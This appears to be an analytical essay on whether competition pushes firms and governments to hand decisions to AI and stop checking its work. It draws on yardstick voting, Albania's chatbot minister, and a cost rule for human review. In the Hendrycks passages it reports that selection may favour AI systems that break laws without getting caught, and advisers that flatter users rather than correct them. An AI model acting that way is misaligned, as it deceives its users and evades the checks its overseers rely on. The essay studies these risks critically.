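Voters can partly separate a government's performance from luck by comparing it with governments that face the same conditions. Besley and Case modelled this with two kinds of governor. A good one charges taxpayers what public services cost, and a bad one charges more and wastes the difference. Voters do not know the true cost, so a bad governor can blame high taxes on a recession. But if a neighbouring state with the same costs charges less, voters can tell that the recession does not explain the higher taxes.

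In the simplest version of the model, neighbouring states have identical costs, and voters re-elect a bad governor only if the neighbour's governor is bad too. If half of all governors are bad, comparing the two states halves the chance that voters keep a bad one by mistake.

The evidence from American states fitted the model. Voters were more likely to remove governors who had raised taxes, but a similar rise in neighbouring states cancelled the effect. On one of Besley and Case's estimates, raising a typical family's income tax by $20 more than planned would increase a governor's chance of losing from 50 percent to about 62 percent, but the chance would stay at 50 percent if the neighbours did the same. The estimate rests on only 85 elections and is imprecise. Besley and Case also mention a rival explanation, that voters have their own idea of a reasonable tax rise and neighbours' taxes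 happen to track it.

A government that followed better advice would win more often if voters compared its growth with that of neighbouring countries. Suppose most of the luck in the growth example came from world conditions, and the comparison cut the standard deviation of luck from 1 point to 0.5. The deferring government would then win 84 percent of its elections instead of 69 percent. If one in ten challengers would defer, deferring governments would hold office about 26 percent of the time, up from 15 percent.

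If the neighbours all followed the same advice, however, a government that joined them would only match their growth and win half its elections, while one that refused would win 16 percent. Comparison with neighbours therefore does little for the half of a group of states that adopts good advice later, except protect them from falling behind.

Governors also adjusted before voters could act. When neighbouring states raised taxes by a dollar, a state typically raised its own by 10 to 15 cents on the joint estimates, and by more on some others. Because governors adapt in this way, the number who lose understates the pressure on the rest. In the model, however, a bad governor whose costs are so high that re-election looks hopeless has no reason to hold back, and wastes as much as possible before leaving.

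### Voters who dislike the adviser

Voters may object to a government's adviser as well as its results, especially if the adviser is a machine. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, about six in ten Americans said that AI should play no role in deciding how to govern the country. Europeans seemed more open to the idea in 2021, when a survey by Spain's IE University found that 51 percent favoured giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. Neither survey measured whether people would vote against a politician who used AI.

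Candidates who promised to follow an AI have done badly. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising that a chatbot would make all his decisions, and won about 3 percent of the vote. In Britain's general election that year, Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as the human representative of "AI Steve" and won 179 votes. Unknown independents usually get few votes whatever they promise, so these results are weak evidence of how voters would treat an established party that made the same promise.

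Leaders who use AI more modestly have also been criticized. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and its French rival Le Chat for a second opinion. Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University, responded, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Kristersson's spokesman said he did not give the tools sensitive information. Asking for a second opinion is far from deferring to AI, but commentators and researchers still criticized him. Their reaction is a poor guide to what ordinary voters think.

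In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister and said it would take over public tenders and free them from corruption. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the state's IT agency built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. A year later, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders.

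In the press, Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called the minister a smokescreen for embezzlement, and Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania’s AI Turn*, asked who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. Rama defended Diella at the United Nations in September 2026 as a way to make services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026).

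Diella, Albania's AI minister, seems to have decided very little. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated government notice, describes the use of AI in public tenders as a goal for the following autumn. Diella also presented a plan for centralised purchasing in a video, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci”- Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve*. The government therefore advertised its deference to AI before it had deferred much. Voters have had little chance to judge the arrangement, because Rama's party won its fourth term in May 2025, four months before Diella's appointment.

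Suppose voters in the growth example dislike visible reliance on AI, and this loses a government as many votes as half a point of growth wins. A government that openly follows the advice then wins 50 percent of elections, the same as one that ignores it. If the dislike loses it as many votes as 0.8 points of growth would win, it wins 38 percent. A government that follows the same advice in secret still wins 69 percent.

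Elections would then favour politicians who hide their advisers. Hiding them is usually easy, since nobody outside an office knows which draft came from a chatbot. In March 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* obtained some of the questions that Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT, including which podcasts he should appear on, but only through a freedom of information request. The disclosure evidently did not end his career, since he became business secretary six months later.

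### Agencies that outlive governments

Agencies make most public decisions, and voters cannot remove them. Politicians can close them, but do so less often than markets close firms. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of the 175 American federal agencies that existed in 1923 were still there fifty years later, a closure rate of about 0.3 percent a year.

Kaufman missed agencies that opened and closed between those dates. In 2002, David Lewis found that 62 percent of agencies created after 1946 were gone by 1997. Closure was therefore fairly common, but he did not identify performance as the main reason. Agencies were most at risk when their political opponents came to power. The Trump administration began to dismantle the aid agency USAID in early 2025, less than a month after taking office, which was too short a time to review the results of thousands of projects.

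Performance may influence budgets a little more. George W. Bush's administration graded federal programmes on how well they worked, and John Gilmour and Lewis compared the grades of 234 programmes with the president's budget for 2004. Better grades went with more money in departments that Democrats had traditionally favoured, but not in the others. An agency that ignored better advice could thus lose funds under one president and keep them under the next without changing its staff or decisions.

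## The argument that competition will force deference to AI

Competition has so far done little to make governments follow better advice, and it has mostly worked slowly among firms. Some writers on AI safety expect AI advisers to make competitive pressure much stronger, enough to force leaders to hand over decisions to AI whether or not they want to.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions than company managers about investment and supply chains. A company that kept strict human oversight would then be at a serious disadvantage and might be unable to compete. Firms also have other incentives to use AI. A developer can copy a trained AI system cheaply, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay taxes and follow labour laws when they hire people but have few such obligations when they use AI. Once firms expect AI to take over a kind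 of work, they stop training people to do it, which makes the takeover more likely.

They expect similar pressure on states. A country that left defence, economic planning and regulation to people could lose ground to rivals that gave AI more power. Rulers may also prefer AI officials because AIs they can control would not take bribes or build power bases of their own. In 2024, MacInnes and colleagues argued more generally that among competing states "what is effective becomes mandatory", even if it is bad for people.

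States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives ordinary people influence over both. Kulveit and colleagues worry more about people losing this influence than about AI giving bad advice. If AI did the work, people could lose it even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made an earlier version of the argument. In his scenario, people check an AI system's work carefully at first. After months or years without having to correct it, they drop the checks "in the name of efficiency". They then give the system vaguer instructions, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist handing over this control fall behind.

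Hendrycks also applies natural selection to AI systems. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions and that their generations could last minutes instead of decades. He expects the systems that spread fastest to be selfish, meaning they spread at people's expense. For example, a system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument.

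If Hendrycks is right, selection acts on both firms and their advisers. A wholesaler survives by making money, but an AI adviser survives by keeping its users, and Hendrycks notes that a system can spread merely by appearing useful. So an adviser that flattered Brook's purchasing director might outsell one that corrected her, and Brook could take decades to notice that the flattery was costing it £1 million a year.

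Short generations do not guarantee fast selection either. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Developers update browsers weekly, yet Microsoft did not retire Internet Explorer until 2022, 14 years after Google released Chrome. Microsoft's monopoly had protected its browser. The speed of selection depended on how quickly users switched, and AI systems that companies have built into their daily work may be just as hard to replace.

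### What AI changes and what it leaves alone

AI helps most with two of the five conditions for competition to remove actors that don't defer: the second, that some rivals follow the advice, and the fifth, that successors do too. A forecast costing £150,000 a year was not worth buying for a small wholesaler that would gain only £100,000 from it. At £2,000 a year, nearly every wholesaler can afford it, including new ones. In the earlier model of entry and exit, raising the share of newcomers that defer from 30 to 90 percent raised the deferring share of the industry from 39 to 93 percent, even though firms closed just as often.

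AI can also strengthen the third condition, that the gain shows in results, by widening the gap. Suppose Arden's adviser improves pricing, hiring, maintenance and deliveries as well as ordering, and each improvement is worth £1 million a year. Arden now earns £8 million to Brook's £3 million. If both reinvest half their profits, Arden grows 10 percentage points a year faster, and Brook's share of their combined sales falls from 50 to 10 percent in 22 years instead of 110. With the same luck as before, Arden takes about three years, instead of 68, to reach a 95 percent chance of being ahead.

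But Brook could go without the adviser for two years despite that gap, see its share fall only from 50 to 45 percent, and then subscribe to the same adviser. When AI advice is cheap, a firm that has gone without it is therefore more likely to adopt it than to close.

AI does not remove the noise and delay. Warehouse fires and wet summers will still happen, and although AI can draft a railway plan in an afternoon, nobody will know whether the plan was good until the trains run.

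Most sources of slack, such as a patient bank, a licence or a lack of nearby shops, protect a firm from rivals with AI advisers as well as they do from other rivals. But slack can shrink in a trade with many competitors. If AI cut most wholesalers' costs by 4 percent of sales and they passed the saving on to customers, Brook would have to match their prices and would lose £1 million a year.

AI also doesn't create more states or make them cease to exist more often. A government that refuses AI advice may lag behind its neighbours for decades and still keep its independence.

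The first condition is that the advice is better by the measure that decides survival. Whether it holds depends on the adviser and the user. The same AI adviser helped strong Kenyan business owners and hurt weak ones, and firms in an industry that all use one model will make the same mistakes.

### Using AI and ceasing to check it

A firm can use AI for every decision and still have people check the results. Competition may force firms to use AI without forcing them to stop checking it, and most of the measured gains come from using AI rather than from removing the checks. The predictions of Hendrycks and of Kulveit and colleagues hold only if people also stop checking.

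Suppose an AI system writes 50,000 orders a year for Arden, and a buyer who is paid £30 an hour spends three minutes checking each one. The checks cost £75,000 a year, less than a tenth of a percent of sales. A rival that skipped the checks and reinvested half the savings would grow only 0.15 percentage points a year faster. At that rate, Arden's share of the two firms' combined sales would take nearly 1,500 years to fall from 50 to 10 percent.

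The result changes if AI multiplies the number of decisions. With 5 million smaller orders a year, the same checks would cost £7.5 million, more than Arden's whole profit in the original example. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this will be the general pattern, because the cost of automating work is falling quickly while the cost of verifying it depends on people's limited time. They warn that companies deploying AI without verification could lead to a "Hollow Economy", in which output looks valuable but isn't.

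Catalini accepts part of the competition argument. According to MIT Sloan, he said calls to limit AI to assisting human workers are unlikely to succeed because competitive pressure to deploy it is too strong. But he recommends that companies build verification into their use of AI, with tools to monitor its output and people who step in when needed.

### When checking pays

A simple rule shows when a firm gains by having a person review an AI system's decision. Review pays when

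p × L > r + d

Here p is the chance of a serious error that the reviewer would catch, L is what the error would cost, r is the cost of the review and d is the cost of the delay. The table applies the rule to two decisions by the same wholesaler.

| | A yearly supply contract | One price change in the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of the error | £2 million | £500 |
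| Average saving from review | £10,000 | 5p |
| Cost of review | £1,500 | 50p |
| Cost of delay | £500 | 20p |
| Does review pay? | Yes, it saves five times its cost | No, it costs 14 times what it saves |

A wholesaler that insisted on human approval for every price change would lose money to its rivals, as Kulveit and colleagues predict. One that stopped reviewing contracts would also lose money on average. A wholesaler could check a random one in fifty price changes, which would cost about 1p per change and still reveal whether the system had started to go wrong.

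A firm can also use the rule to work out how many decisions without an error it needs to see before it drops its checks. After n such decisions, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Reviewing the supply contracts is worth the cost only if the chance of an error is at least 1 in 1,000, so the wholesaler would need about 3,000 contracts without an error to be reasonably sure it could stop. At 250 contracts a year, that takes 12 years. It would need only about 2,100 price changes without an error, which a large online shop might make in a day. The count should start again with each new version of the model. The people in Hendrycks's scenario who drop their checks after a few good months would have enough evidence to do so for the prices but not for the contracts.

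Competition may still reward firms that drop their checks too soon. A wholesaler that signs ten of these contracts a year saves £20,000 a year by skipping review, but has about a 5 percent chance each year of losing £2 million. After ten years, about 60 percent of the wholesalers that skipped review would have had no serious error, and each would be £200,000 richer than if it had checked. Other firms might then copy these wholesalers, even though they had avoided a loss only by luck.

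The cost of delay can also rise as rivals automate. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a future in which automated companies prefer to trade with each other because it is faster. Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI system to write quotes and earns £200 on each order it wins. Having a person check a quote costs £5, takes an hour and prevents errors that would cost £50 on average. If one buyer in ten takes the first acceptable quote, the delay costs an average of £20 per quote and checking is worthwhile. If eight in ten do, the delay costs £160, and the maker earns more by sending quotes unchecked, even though the AI system is no more reliable than before. A ship under missile attack faces an extreme form of the same pressure to act without a human check.

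Review may also become more expensive. If firms stop training people for work that AI is taking over, fewer people will be able to recognise a bad contract.

### Liability and law

The rule includes only the firm's own losses. Suppose the error in the supply contract is a missing safety test, and £1.8 million of the £2 million loss falls on customers whose chairs collapse. If the wholesaler bears only the remaining £200,000, review saves it £1,000 on average but costs £2,000, so the wholesaler does better without it. If courts make the wholesaler compensate the customers in full, review again saves it £10,000 on average. Liability can therefore make unreviewed deference the losing strategy even if no law mentions AI. It would also weaken the advantage Hendrycks expects for AI systems that break the law, as long as the authorities catch enough of them.

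Liability works poorly when the damages exceed what a firm can pay. A wholesaler with £5 million in reserve cannot pay £50 million in damages, and its owners may decide they have little more to lose. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would pay the damages and could charge more to firms that do not check the AI's advice.

A law can also require review directly. Suppose having a person approve every order costs 1 percent of sales. A wholesaler that did this alone would earn £1 million a year less than its rivals. If every wholesaler had to do it, customers would pay about 1 percent more and no wholesaler would fall behind. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* gives law this role in government too. If AI came to run welfare programmes or the central bank better than officials do, a country might still choose to keep people involved and accept worse results. Law would then be "a key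 mechanism" for maintaining that choice despite competition.

In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a problem that such agreements can't solve. They can help in an arms race, because each side would prefer that both spent less. But some competitors may have an advantage because of what they want. Carlsmith imagines "locusts" that value only growth and would burn a galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner. They would have no reason to sign an agreement, so others would have to restrain them. The same problem arises with a firm whose owner is happy to risk ruin and will never agree to a rule that slows it down.

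Carlsmith also questions whether people lose control when they stop making decisions themselves. Parents who hire a security guard hand over the guarding, but the guard still serves what the parents care about. He thinks human labour will eventually be uncompetitive at almost everything, and he does not favour protecting it in the long run. But human values might still compete if AI systems worked for them. On this view, Brook's owners could defer on every order and still keep the business they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this arrangement would last, because people who contribute nothing have little power to enforce it.

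Restraining competition has its own dangers. Carlsmith lists tyranny, stagnation and the vices of guilds and monopolies, but he concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint.

### Rules that stop at the border

A national rule protects firms only from rivals that also have to follow it. A concrete plant could bear a review requirement costing 1 percent of sales because foreign plants cannot ship wet concrete to its customers. A software company under the same requirement could lose sales to foreign rivals, because its customers can buy from abroad the same afternoon.

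Governments can reduce this problem by applying their rules to everything sold in their markets. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU, including foreign ones, to design those systems so that people can oversee them. But it does not stop an overseas manufacturer from using unchecked AI in its own offices and selling cheaper chairs in Europe.

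Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the more a company gains by getting round it. If some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies might also be those where people had the least influence. Hendrycks thinks global coordination could stop the selection he fears, but he calls such coordination "unprecedented". The understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons shows that rivals can at least agree on a narrow limit.

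### What experts and AI company leaders expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the others' anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. They rated 24 risks for the following five years, including competitive dynamics, a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead.

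Competitive pressure tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 16.6 percent. They thought pragmatic, cost-effective precautions would reduce that chance to 7 percent, one of the largest reductions for any risk.

These figures are rough. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the precautions, so each expert may have imagined different ones. They also caution that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do. The question concerned races to release AI, which are only part of the argument about deference. Overreliance on AI, which is closer to that argument, ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth by severity.

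Saeri and colleagues explain the race much like the liability example, in that a developer that slows down to make its system safer bears the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. AI developers may therefore face the strongest pressure to stop checking AI's work. Anthropic said that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 90 percent of the company's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

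In November 2026 the leaders of these companies argued publicly about how much authority to hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. She also cited the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as favouring turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though he had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for people to keep control of the future.

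Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also said companies may need to slow down or stop when AI helps build the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision. Axios, which had published the report, stood by it. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

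Most of this dispute was about whether people should hand over decisions. Mills describes supporters as arguing from merit, for example that people should drive less once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. The competition argument is that people will have little choice but to hand decisions over. Amodei came closest to it in February 2026, when he told CBS that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.

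His distinction between governing and completing tasks is also compatible with the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A parliament could keep every formal power while its members relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. Each of those is a task, so AI could do all of them without anyone having voted to let it govern.

Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they talk about human control without substantially changing what they build. He also said that all the AI companies are building products that automate increasingly complex work. Any company that slowed down alone would risk losing customers to the others, so leaders' support for human control is weak evidence of what their companies will do.
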